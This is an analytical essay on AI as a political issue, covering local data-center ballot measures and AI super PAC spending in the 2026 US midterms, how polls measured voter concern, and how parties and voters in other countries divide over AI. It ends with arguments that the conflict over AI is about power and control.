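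The overall result is the same in Lundry's count, which has 46 wins in 47 contests. Both counts include 13 measures in which a "yes" vote would have supported a data center, and all 13 failed, so the six extra contests in Lundry's count must be ones in which "yes" meant a restriction. His tracker includes some general rules that residents proposed to stop a data center, even if the ballot did not mention one, which may explain the difference.

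About 260,000 people voted on Lundry's 47 measures, and 73% of them chose the restrictive side. The table shows the average restrictive vote for each type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
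| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a set size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Process rule that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a data center seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The restrictive side lost only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a process rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects were approved. Lundry concludes that people vote against a data center they can picture and are less interested in procedures. However, the towns differed in more than the wording of their measures, and there were only five process rules to judge from.

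These landslides don't show how the whole country would vote. Most of the votes took place where residents were already angry enough to organize or officials were worried enough to call one. Some campaigns also faced almost no opposition. In Monterey Park, the developer withdrew three months before the vote, and Governing reports that nobody formally campaigned against the ban.

The measures passed easily in both Republican and Democratic areas. Wilmington is in Clinton County, Ohio, where Trump won about three quarters of the vote in 2024. Alhambra, a city of 80,000, is in Los Angeles County, where Kamala Harris won about 65%. When Lundry wrote, with some ballots still uncounted, 83% of Alhambra's votes were for locking in the city's ban on data centers.

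Morgan County, Illinois, allows a closer comparison because the whole county voted on data centers. Trump won roughly 65% there in 2024, and 88% of voters chose restriction in 2026. If the same people voted both times, at least four in five Trump voters backed restriction, because everyone else could account for only 35 of the 88 points, leaving 53 to come from Trump's 65. Democrats were keener to vote in 2026, so the electorate was probably less Republican. But even if Republicans made up only 55% of it, at least 78% of them would have backed restriction. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, also saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans had voted in the places that passed restrictions.

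### The super PACs

The AI industry tried to influence the elections through super PACs, but it was divided. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, most of it through two rival networks. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

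Public First wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money is not spent on elections. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. Groups that promote AI have spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The industry has so far kept allies in both parties, unlike energy companies on climate change.

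Most of the money went into primaries. The two networks spent $50.7 million on them, including more than $20 million on Alex Bores's campaign for a heavily Democratic seat in New York City. Leading the Future opposed Bores because of his work on the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him with about $15 million. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

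The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it had announced at its launch. In October, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

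Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC look more successful than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that was the model for the AI groups. Fairshake advertised a win rate of roughly 92%. It had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. The table therefore covers only closely fought or unexpectedly difficult races. It draws on Sataua's article and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the amounts include some primary spending.

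| Race | Candidate helped | Source of the AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and an allied group, $4.8 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
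| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 | Won |
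| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

The candidate's party explains these results better than the source of the money does. Both Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whether their backers wanted light regulation or safeguards. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat won with Leading the Future's support.

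### Separating data centers from the Democratic wave

Democrats did well almost everywhere in November. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that by November 6 they had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. In a year like that, nearly any group that supported Republicans in close races would have a poor record.

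South Carolina is the best evidence that AI had a separate effect. Graham had received far more AI money than any other candidate in a competitive general-election race, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" throughout the campaign. Andrews won by 4.4 points in a state that Trump had carried by about 18. But the Republican senator Roger Marshall also lost in Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points. AI groups spent only $81,000 there, so a Democrat could evidently win a strongly Republican state without running against a candidate known for AI money.

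Mamo pointed out that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Husted made a similar change in Ohio. He had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers require. Sherrod Brown still called him "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Both Republicans lost despite changing position, though we can't know how much worse they would have done if they hadn't.

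The evidence from campaign advertising is mixed. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek, well above the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in total. But an analysis by Dave Vorland, reported in the libertarian magazine Reason, found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Vorland's employer has technology companies among its partners. Christian Britschgi, who wrote the Reason article, suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats couldn't gain much by attacking them. Campaigns may also have run these advertisements mostly in difficult districts, where any Democrat would have received a smaller share of the vote.

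### How much the issue mattered to voters

Poll results seem to differ widely on how much AI mattered in the election. When the NBC News exit poll asked what had shaped people's choice for Congress, 56% rated AI and data centers as either crucial or major. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in his firm's survey AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

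The two polls measured different things. NBC News asked voters to rate the importance of each issue, so one person could call several crucial or major. Government corruption reached 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74% and immigration enforcement 73%. With the 56% for AI and data centers, these add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues crucial or major. Cygnal's result, as Buchanan described it, comes from a list of competing reasons. An issue that was every voter's third concern could score 100% in the first kind of question and zero in the second.

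The name given to the issue can also affect poll results. NBC News combined AI with data centers, while Buchanan spoke only of AI. A voter who blamed a data center for a high electricity bill could call "AI and data centers" a major factor in the first poll and choose the cost of living in the second. Britschgi makes a similar point about an October NBC News poll. Only 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, but the most common answer, the cost of living, could include anger about data centers.

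In other polls, too, far more voters called AI data centers crucial than named them as their most important issue. About a quarter of voters called them crucial in the AP Voter Poll, close to the 23% in the NBC News exit poll. In the TrueDot.ai survey, 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which placed them 14th of 15 issues. An even spread across the list would have given each issue about 7%.

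TrueDot.ai also tested the effect of question wording by randomly dividing its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half was asked first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only people who said yes were asked how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said that data centers had influenced their vote. Because the halves were random, the 24-point gap comes from the wording alone. Although OpenAI would probably prefer the lower figure, its funding doesn't explain the gap.

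Many people will say an issue influenced them at least a little if the question assumes that it did. The direct version therefore probably exaggerates the influence of data centers, while the version with a filter may miss people who say no without much thought. Data centers probably had some influence on between a third and a little over half of voters, and were the most important issue for only 1 to 3%.

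A loyal Democrat can truthfully call data centers crucial and still vote as usual, so even that doesn't show how many votes changed. If 3% of voters had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of data centers, the margin would have moved by 6 points, since each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other. That would have been enough to decide the South Carolina race. But many of the people who put data centers first must have been Democrats already, so the real effect was probably smaller. It could have tipped a few close contests but not produced a national landslide.

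Lundry thinks the cost of living decided the election and that data centers were the part of it people could see. Voters can reject a building site, he writes, but not grocery prices. His explanation fits the landslides on the local measures and the low ranking of data centers among national issues. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. That result also fits his explanation, since people can want strict rules for an industry without choosing a senator on that basis.

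### Whether supporters of AI were likelier to lose

Newsweek claimed the day after the election that the members of Congress most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose their seats. Its main evidence was that 13 of the 15 House Republicans defeated so far, or 87%, had "booster" ratings on its scorecard. This figure supports the claim only if boosters made up a smaller share of all the Republicans who could have lost. If they made up 87% of that group too, boosters lost at the same rate as other Republicans.

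Call that unknown share b. If N Republicans were at risk, bN of them were boosters, of whom 13 lost, and (1 − b)N were not, of whom 2 lost. Dividing the first rate of defeat by the second gives

relative risk = (13 / bN) ÷ (2 / (1 − b)N) = 6.5 × (1 − b) / b.

If 70% of House Republicans were AI boosters, boosters were 2.8 times as likely to lose as other Republicans. If 90% were, boosters were less likely to lose. Newsweek's article doesn't give the share for all House Republicans or for those in competitive seats. The share in competitive seats would be the better comparison because members in safe seats were in little danger. NOTUS classified nearly 70% of the Republicans it covered as positive about AI, but it used a different method. Even if the share was 70% and a member's view of AI made no difference, there would be about a 13% chance that at least 13 of 15 defeated members were boosters.

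The count was also far from complete. Democrats won 215 House seats in 2024, so 259 seats was a net gain of 44, nearly three times the number of defeats on Newsweek's list. Open seats and new district boundaries account for some of the difference, but the list also lacked defeats that were called later. On the day of Newsweek's article, White listed Michigan's 4th District as too close to call, and the Republican incumbent, Bill Huizenga, lost.

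The evidence from the Senate is weaker still. Newsweek says that two of five defeated Republican senators were boosters, naming Jon Husted and Ashley Hinson. But Hinson was a House member running for an open Senate seat, and Newsweek itself had described Husted's pre-election score on data centers, 3.2 out of 5, as mixed. White's reports on the races show that at least four sitting Republican senators lost: Husted, Graham, Collins and Marshall. Graham had no score because she had joined the Senate only in July, after the death of her brother, Lindsey Graham.

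The defeated incumbents were mostly Republicans, and Republicans in Congress are more favorable to data centers than Democrats. A list of the losers would therefore include many supporters of data centers even if no voter had cared about AI. Showing that AI affected the results would require comparing supporters with skeptics of the same party in similar districts. Newsweek's figures don't establish its claim, though it could still be true.

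### Voters on one side, lawmakers on two

On Newsweek's scorecard, the average Republican in Congress leans toward supporting data centers and the average Democrat leans against them. Among voters, majorities of both parties oppose having one nearby, though the size of the majority differs by about 25 points.

Local votes make it easier for Republicans to oppose a data center without having to decide whether Trump was right about AI. Someone in Wilmington could vote to overturn the rezoning and also vote for every Republican on the same ballot. The city council had approved the project, so the vote was also about whether residents or officials should have the final say. In the TrueDot.ai survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, and 23% said that the data centers themselves had.

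State policy could make data centers a partisan issue. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoriums on new data centers. Republicans who opposed a site in their own town would then have to decide whether to support a statewide halt ordered by a Democrat. They may well support it at first. Trump won Ohio by 11 points, yet 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University.

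## How parties in other countries divide over AI

Each American party contains people who would belong to separate parties in much of the world. Bernie Sanders and Reid Hoffman, for example, would probably be in different parties under proportional representation. The small party gaps in American polls could therefore come more from the breadth of the two parties than from anything about AI. Countries with many parties are a good place to test this, because socialists, greens, free-market liberals and nationalists there each have to take their own position on AI.

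### Speeches in 33 parliaments

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026 to study what politicians said about AI and work. The countries include the United States and much of Europe, along with Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The sample is not random, because they could use only countries whose official records identified individual speeches.

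A search for AI-related terms in each language produced 19,411 speeches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified 5,317 that connected AI or automation to work. For each of these, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and up to two kinds of response the speaker wanted.

| Response | Share of all mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Help for companies adopting AI, infrastructure, a national AI strategy |
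| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Worker rights, limits on surveillance, moratoriums, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning, lessons in using AI |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

The coding seems reliable enough for these broad categories. A human coder who labeled 538 speeches agreed with the model 97.8% of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work. On the labels for threat, opportunity and response, the model scored just under 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels. A second coder labeled 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and agreed about relevance 85.8% of the time. The researchers did not give the model each speaker's party, though the wording of a speech can reveal it.

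The near absence of compensation is surprising because research on earlier automation mostly assumed that machines would hurt some workers and that parties would then argue over how to help them. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have produced a large, stable group of losers. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers Western Europe, points to another possible reason. Workers in jobs highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their earnings and prospects, and people who expect to gain have less reason to demand redistribution.

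To compare parties across countries, Chueri and Törnberg grouped them into seven families and estimated the probability p that a speech would contain a given label:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + year + party family + country + individual party.

The model includes a country term so that differences between countries are not mistaken for differences between parties. If nearly everyone in one parliament praises AI, that counts as a country effect, not as an effect of the party families that are largest there. "Liberal" in the table has its European sense, which usually means centrists who favor free markets.

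| Party family | Description of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often threat than opportunity | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally often | Enablement, with a substantial minority for regulation |
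| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in about a third | Enablement |
| Radical right | Much like the mainstream right, with slightly more mention of threat | Enablement |

This is close to the order one would expect from the parties' views on business and labor, which suggests that positions on AI in parliaments partly follow the left-right divide, at least when the subject is work. But the sharpest break is between the radical left and nearly everyone else. Social democrats and conservatives, who lead many of the governments in the study, both favor adoption on balance. Social democrats are divided much as American Democrats are. Those who see AI as a threat generally want rules, while those who see it as an opportunity overwhelmingly want investment.

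The categories are also broader than they sound. Within regulation and restriction, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, at 36.1%. Another 23.7% concerned regulation compatible with innovation, which a supporter of AI could easily want. Algorithmic monitoring and management, the part most specific to AI at work, made up only 13%. Enablement includes a good deal of public investment, so a socialist who wants the state to build its own AI and a conservative who wants subsidies for business could both fall under it.

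Parliamentary speeches about AI and work are also rare, though they rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. The study uses an average of about 160 relevant speeches per parliament, although its main results hold without Singapore and Taiwan, where the subject came up most.

A party can also talk mostly about investment in its speeches and still vote for extensive rules. In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the EU's AI law by 523 votes to 46, a majority that needed many members from the center-right and liberal groups. The study also covers only work, where left and right have had positions for more than a century, so we can't tell from it whether parties divide the same way over children's chatbots or catastrophic risk.

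### Why the radical right favors adoption

Radical-right parties mostly present AI as an opportunity, which is the least expected result in the study. Several earlier studies found that workers exposed to automation were more likely to support these parties, so the parties would seem to have good reason to campaign against AI.

Chueri and Törnberg attribute this to the parties' usual themes. A nationalist party can easily argue that its country must not fall behind its rivals in AI, but calls for stronger unions and workplace rules fit less well with its usual message. It can also blame immigration for workers' insecurity, as populists did during earlier automation.

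Another possibility is that AI threatens different voters than earlier automation did. Some of the earlier research concerned factory robots, whereas AI also threatens office workers such as translators and accountants. A radical-right party may see little to gain from defending them. If so, its position could change once driverless vehicles or better robots began to replace more of its own supporters. The right-wing populist Josh Hawley has attacked the AI industry in the United States, but few radical-right parties in the study have taken up the issue.

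### Governing and opposition parties

Parties in government speak more favorably about AI than parties in opposition, even after accounting for party family, country and year. They more often call AI an opportunity and propose investment, while opposition parties more often call it a threat and propose regulation. Both mention training about equally often. The gap between government and opposition is smaller than the gap between the radical left and the right, and it doesn't prove that taking office changes a party's views.

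Being in government might affect a party's attitude to AI. A government has to answer for economic growth and run public services that AI could make cheaper. Britain's social democratic Labour government has called AI "a golden opportunity". An opposition party can emphasise the risks without having to find that growth or those savings elsewhere.

Since January 2025, the Republicans have been both the party of the right and the party of the president, so American data from this period can't show whether ideology or being in power makes them friendlier to AI. Researchers can separate the two by comparing 33 countries, some with governments of the left and others of the right, and they find that both matter. Part of the present difference between the American parties could therefore shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

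*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew surveys from 25 countries. In most of these countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. The shift in Americans' confidence in federal regulation after Trump replaced Biden fits this wider pattern.

### Two scales in Britain

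Party and left–right position are not the only ways to measure political views. *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025) uses two scales that the British Social Attitudes survey has long included. The left–right scale covers economic questions, such as whether the government should redistribute income. The libertarian–authoritarian scale covers authority and social order, such as whether schools should teach obedience and whether courts should give stiffer sentences. A person can be left-wing on the economy and authoritarian about crime, or the reverse.

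The researchers compared the most left-wing third of their sample with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. Each third contained about 1,080 people. Participants rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. The net score is the benefit rating minus the concern rating, and ranges from −3 to +3. In the table, a positive difference means the right-wing or authoritarian group was more favorable.

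| Use of AI | Right minus left | Authoritarian minus libertarian |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Facial recognition by police | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Large language models | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Detecting cancer risk | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robotic care assistants | +0.1 | −0.3 |
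| Driverless cars | 0.0 | −0.5 |

A survey with only a left–right scale would have found no political difference over driverless cars, because left-wing and right-wing people both gave them an average score of −0.7. But libertarians averaged −0.4 and authoritarians −0.9. If the left and the right each contained equal numbers of libertarians and authoritarians, both sides would average −0.65, almost the same as the −0.7 the survey found.

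Right-wing and authoritarian views both go with support for using AI in policing and welfare, so a party whose voters hold both would be much more favorable to these uses than a party whose voters are left-wing and libertarian. These uses also involve the state's power over individuals, about which parties already disagree. If AI became a party issue in Britain, the dispute could well start with one of them rather than with chatbots.

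The left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales also relate to different reasons for liking or disliking AI. Worry about jobs mostly divides left from right. In the left-wing group, 62% worried that robotic care assistants would lead to job losses, compared with 44% of the right-wing group, while libertarians and authoritarians differed by only 2 percentage points. Belief in AI's speed and efficiency more often divides libertarians from authoritarians. For large language models, 62% of libertarians and 50% of authoritarians chose this as a benefit, while left and right differed by one point.

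Sippy and colleagues then adjusted for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education. Most of the political differences remained, but the one between libertarians and authoritarians over robotic care assistants disappeared. Each point toward the authoritarian end of the scale was associated with a score 0.52 higher for police facial recognition, compared with 0.18 for each point toward the right. Politics and personal characteristics together explained only 16% of the variation in views of facial recognition, 9% for welfare decisions and 5% or less for each of the other uses. Comparing only the outer thirds makes the divisions look larger than they are across the whole population.

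The British groups were much closer on regulation. Laws and regulations would make 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group more comfortable with AI. Libertarians, who might be expected to want less government, chose this answer more often than authoritarians, by 77% to 67%. They may have seen the laws as protection from the police and welfare offices. The question also asked what would make people more comfortable, so people who were already comfortable had less reason to choose any safeguard. Income and digital skills were more closely related to the answers than either political scale.

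### Voters elsewhere

A larger experiment found that being on the left or right had even less influence on people's views about regulation. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies set the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could estimate how much each affected people's choices.

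Participants chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their position on the left–right scale did not affect how much they supported regulation or which kind they preferred. But people who favored international cooperation, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, were keener on international rules. As in Britain, a left–right scale alone would not have shown this difference.

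Party support is linked to some views about how AI should behave. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans in March 2024. They asked how much accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting positive social values mattered in choosing an AI service. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats rated all four as more important than other people in their countries did. On bias, the party difference was larger in Germany, even though digital policy is generally less partisan there. The study compares Greens supporters with all other Germans, so it can't show whether views among German voters follow a left-right pattern.

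Survey questions that name a government divide people in other countries at least as much as they do in the United States. In Germany, 43% of people with a favorable view of the radical-right Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view. Australians were more divided than Americans over whether to trust the United States to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues found that 53% of right-wing Australians did, compared with 15% of left-wing Australians, a gap of 38 points. The gap between American conservatives and liberals was 25 points.

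Politicians are more divided than voters in other countries too, as they usually are in the United States. If voters learn their party's position from its leaders, they may not yet have learned of the division in parliaments. But conservative and social democratic parties give their supporters a broadly similar message about adopting AI. The clearest opposition comes from the radical left, which is small in most countries. Most voters' own parties are therefore not telling them to oppose AI, and voters would rarely hear that message in a parliamentary debate anyway.

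### Countries compared with parties

Where people live predicts their attitude to AI better than their party does. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were generally more positive than people elsewhere. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reported that products and services using AI made 62% of people in Britain nervous, compared with an international average of 50%. This 12-point gap is twice the difference between the British left and right over whether laws would make them more comfortable with AI, though the questions are not the same.

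Pew's surveys allow a closer comparison, because they asked people in every country whether they were more concerned than excited about AI. The share who were more concerned ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea. A fairer measure than those extremes is how much of the variation in answers country accounts for. If each country counts equally, that is about 4%, since the variance between the 25 national figures is 0.0091 and the total variance is 0.227. Among Americans, party accounted for 0.01% of the variation that year and 1.7% in 2023.

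Some of the variation between countries comes from how Pew conducted its surveys. It used telephone interviews in some places and face-to-face or online surveys in others, and about a quarter of Indians did not choose any of the three main answers. Even if differences between countries do account for 4% of the variation, nearly all of the disagreement is within countries.

Legislators also don't always share the public's worries about AI. Americans and Italians were the most concerned of the 25 publics surveyed. Chueri and Törnberg found that Italian legislators' speeches on AI and work were among the more likely to describe a threat, while American legislators' speeches leaned strongly toward opportunity.

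## The claim that the conflict is about power

Party is a poor guide to how Americans feel about AI, and left–right position is a poor guide to how people elsewhere want to regulate it. Some critics of the AI industry think the real conflict is between the people who decide how to use AI and the people who live with their decisions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Executives, investors and officials decide where organizations adopt AI and what it does there.
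2. Much of the cost falls on people who had no say, in lost work, lower pay, higher electricity bills or less discretion in their jobs.
3. Those people vote for both parties.
4. The main line of conflict over AI therefore runs between the deciders and everyone else.

The first three steps are broadly right, although millions of people also took up chatbots without anyone telling them to. The fourth holds only if the people who are harmed blame the people who made the decisions. People can have opposed interests without fighting over them, and a bookkeeper who loses her job to software might blame immigration, the president or bad luck. A small party gap doesn't show that people blame the decision-makers. The gap on genetically modified food was also close to zero, and a lack of party cues largely explains it.

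### Who chooses a technology

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner defines politics as "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", along with what people do within them. By that definition, a factory owner who buys a machine can be making a political decision. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II put new molding machines into his Chicago factory, which made grain reapers, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled workers ran the machines and produced worse castings at a higher cost. But McCormick was fighting a union of skilled molders. He abandoned the machines after three years, and by then they had helped him destroy the union.

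Winner stresses that nobody plotted the outcome in another of his examples, the mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. The machine saved about $5 to $7 a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though total tomato production rose. By the late 1970s the harvester had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests, and the university replied that their reasoning would rule out all research with any practical use.

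Winner separates the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its design. The design decisions matter even to people who think AI is unstoppable. A reader of Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, wrote in to say that AI is a question of technology and economics, not politics, and that it will come whatever anyone thinks. Even if that is right, a hospital can still choose whether a nurse may overrule the software. Winner also observes that people who object to a particular machine tend to look like opponents of technology in general.

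The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the economic part of the argument in *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology eventually raises everyone's wages. Employers have a reason to compete for workers when a machine helps people produce more, but not when it replaces them. In an interview with Viswanath, *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Johnson said that "eventually" took 120 years in the Industrial Revolution, and that conditions improved through political effort, not automatically.

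Acemoglu and Johnson call automation that barely raises productivity "so-so automation". If a machine does a $20-an-hour job for $19, the employer gains $1 an hour while the worker loses a $20 wage. Johnson's example is a fast-food chain that plans to take drive-through orders by chatbot. He doubts that ordering will improve or that the remaining staff will earn more.

Neither economist opposes automation itself. They point to the decades after the Second World War, when American unions accepted new machines but insisted that employers train workers to run them. New tasks and strong unions together spread the gains. Gans's *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* summarizes their view that both weakened from the 1970s. So much else changed after the war that it is hard to say how much the unions contributed, but the example shows that wages can rise alongside automation. According to MIT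 News, the two economists think that AI's present path is bad for both the economy and democracy, and that each problem makes the other worse.

Employers can gain from AI without eliminating jobs. The cognitive scientist Hagen Blix, who wrote *Why We Fear AI* (2025) with Ingeborg Glimmer, sees AI chiefly as a way to push down wages. For example, an agency could keep all its translators but pay them half as much to correct a machine's drafts, a loss that wouldn't show up in layoff counts.

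The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, is more concerned with who AI makes decisions about. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) describes AI as mostly "used on us, not by us". Banks, employers and courts use automated systems to judge people who often can't see how the system works, refuse it or appeal. The institute therefore cares less about whether ChatGPT is useful than about whether OpenAI's power is good for society. The report also relies on claims that AI often fails at basic tasks, which are no longer very convincing because AI has improved since then. But its argument about power doesn't depend on them, and more capable systems would give their owners more power.

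In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI could damage democracy even if it works as intended and makes most people materially better off. Ordinary citizens have political influence partly because the economy needs their work, and he expects people whose work is no longer needed to lose that influence.

The AI Populists have turned these ideas into a political strategy. Gage writes that they start from the question "who has power?", while the other factions in her guide start from what AI is. They believe that most people are open to the technology but not to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with its current development. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real harms and as ways to draw people toward larger demands about wealth and power. They think a halt to building data centers would give them time to win those demands. Some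 also favor a "token tax" on AI use, which they hope would get the companies to negotiate.

### Class, control and populism

These writers and campaigners don't all describe the same conflict. The table separates three versions of the argument.

| Version | The two sides | What we should find if it is right | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Owners and workers | Owners favor AI and workers oppose it, whatever their party | Higher wages, or taxes on AI profits |
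| Control | People who decide how to use AI and people who can't refuse it | People want more say even if they like AI or gain from it | Bargaining rights, local votes or a right to opt out |
| Populism | Ordinary people and a self-serving elite | People distrust companies, government and experts alike, and those with populist views dislike AI most | Taking power away from the elite |

If a public hospital uses AI to assign nurses' shifts, the nurses lose control over their working hours. This is hardly a class conflict, since no owner profits. A programmer who owns shares in her employer might grow richer as AI takes over the part of her job she enjoyed. More than half of American households own some stock, often through retirement funds, which also makes it harder to separate owners from workers.

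Blix's argument is mainly about class, and AI Now's is mainly about control. Acemoglu and Johnson combine the two, because they think wages depend on who chooses the technology. The AI Populists use all three versions, which helps them recruit widely but makes their claim harder to test.

### Who wants more control

Most Americans do feel they have little or no control over AI's use in their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*. The figure was 57% in 2025, and 61% wanted more control, according to The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*. In August 2024, 55% had wanted more control. Gleeson's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 53% felt they had little or no control over how AI was involved in their healthcare.

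We can't tell from these answers whom people would like to take control from. Someone who is mildly annoyed that they can't turn off the AI summaries in a search engine could give the same answer as someone who lost a house because they couldn't appeal an automated loan refusal.

Comparing experts with the public is more revealing. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences. The last column applies the formula used earlier for the party gap, treating experts and the public as equal in size.

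| Answer, 2024 | Experts | Public | Difference | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% | +52 | 27% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States | 56% | 17% | +39 | 16% |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 47% | 11% | +36 | 16% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | −25 | 6% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% | −9 | 0.8% |
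| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% | +2 | 0.04% |

The top three differences are much wider than any party gap among voters on AI, except on questions that made people choose a party. Yet experts and the public want more control at almost exactly the same rate. This can fit the control version, because most people who present papers at conferences don't run AI companies, and banks and hospitals use AI on them too. It would count against that version if the experts made the decisions about AI, since people who already have power over it should feel less need for more. Understanding AI, or expecting to gain from it, apparently doesn't make people feel in charge of it.

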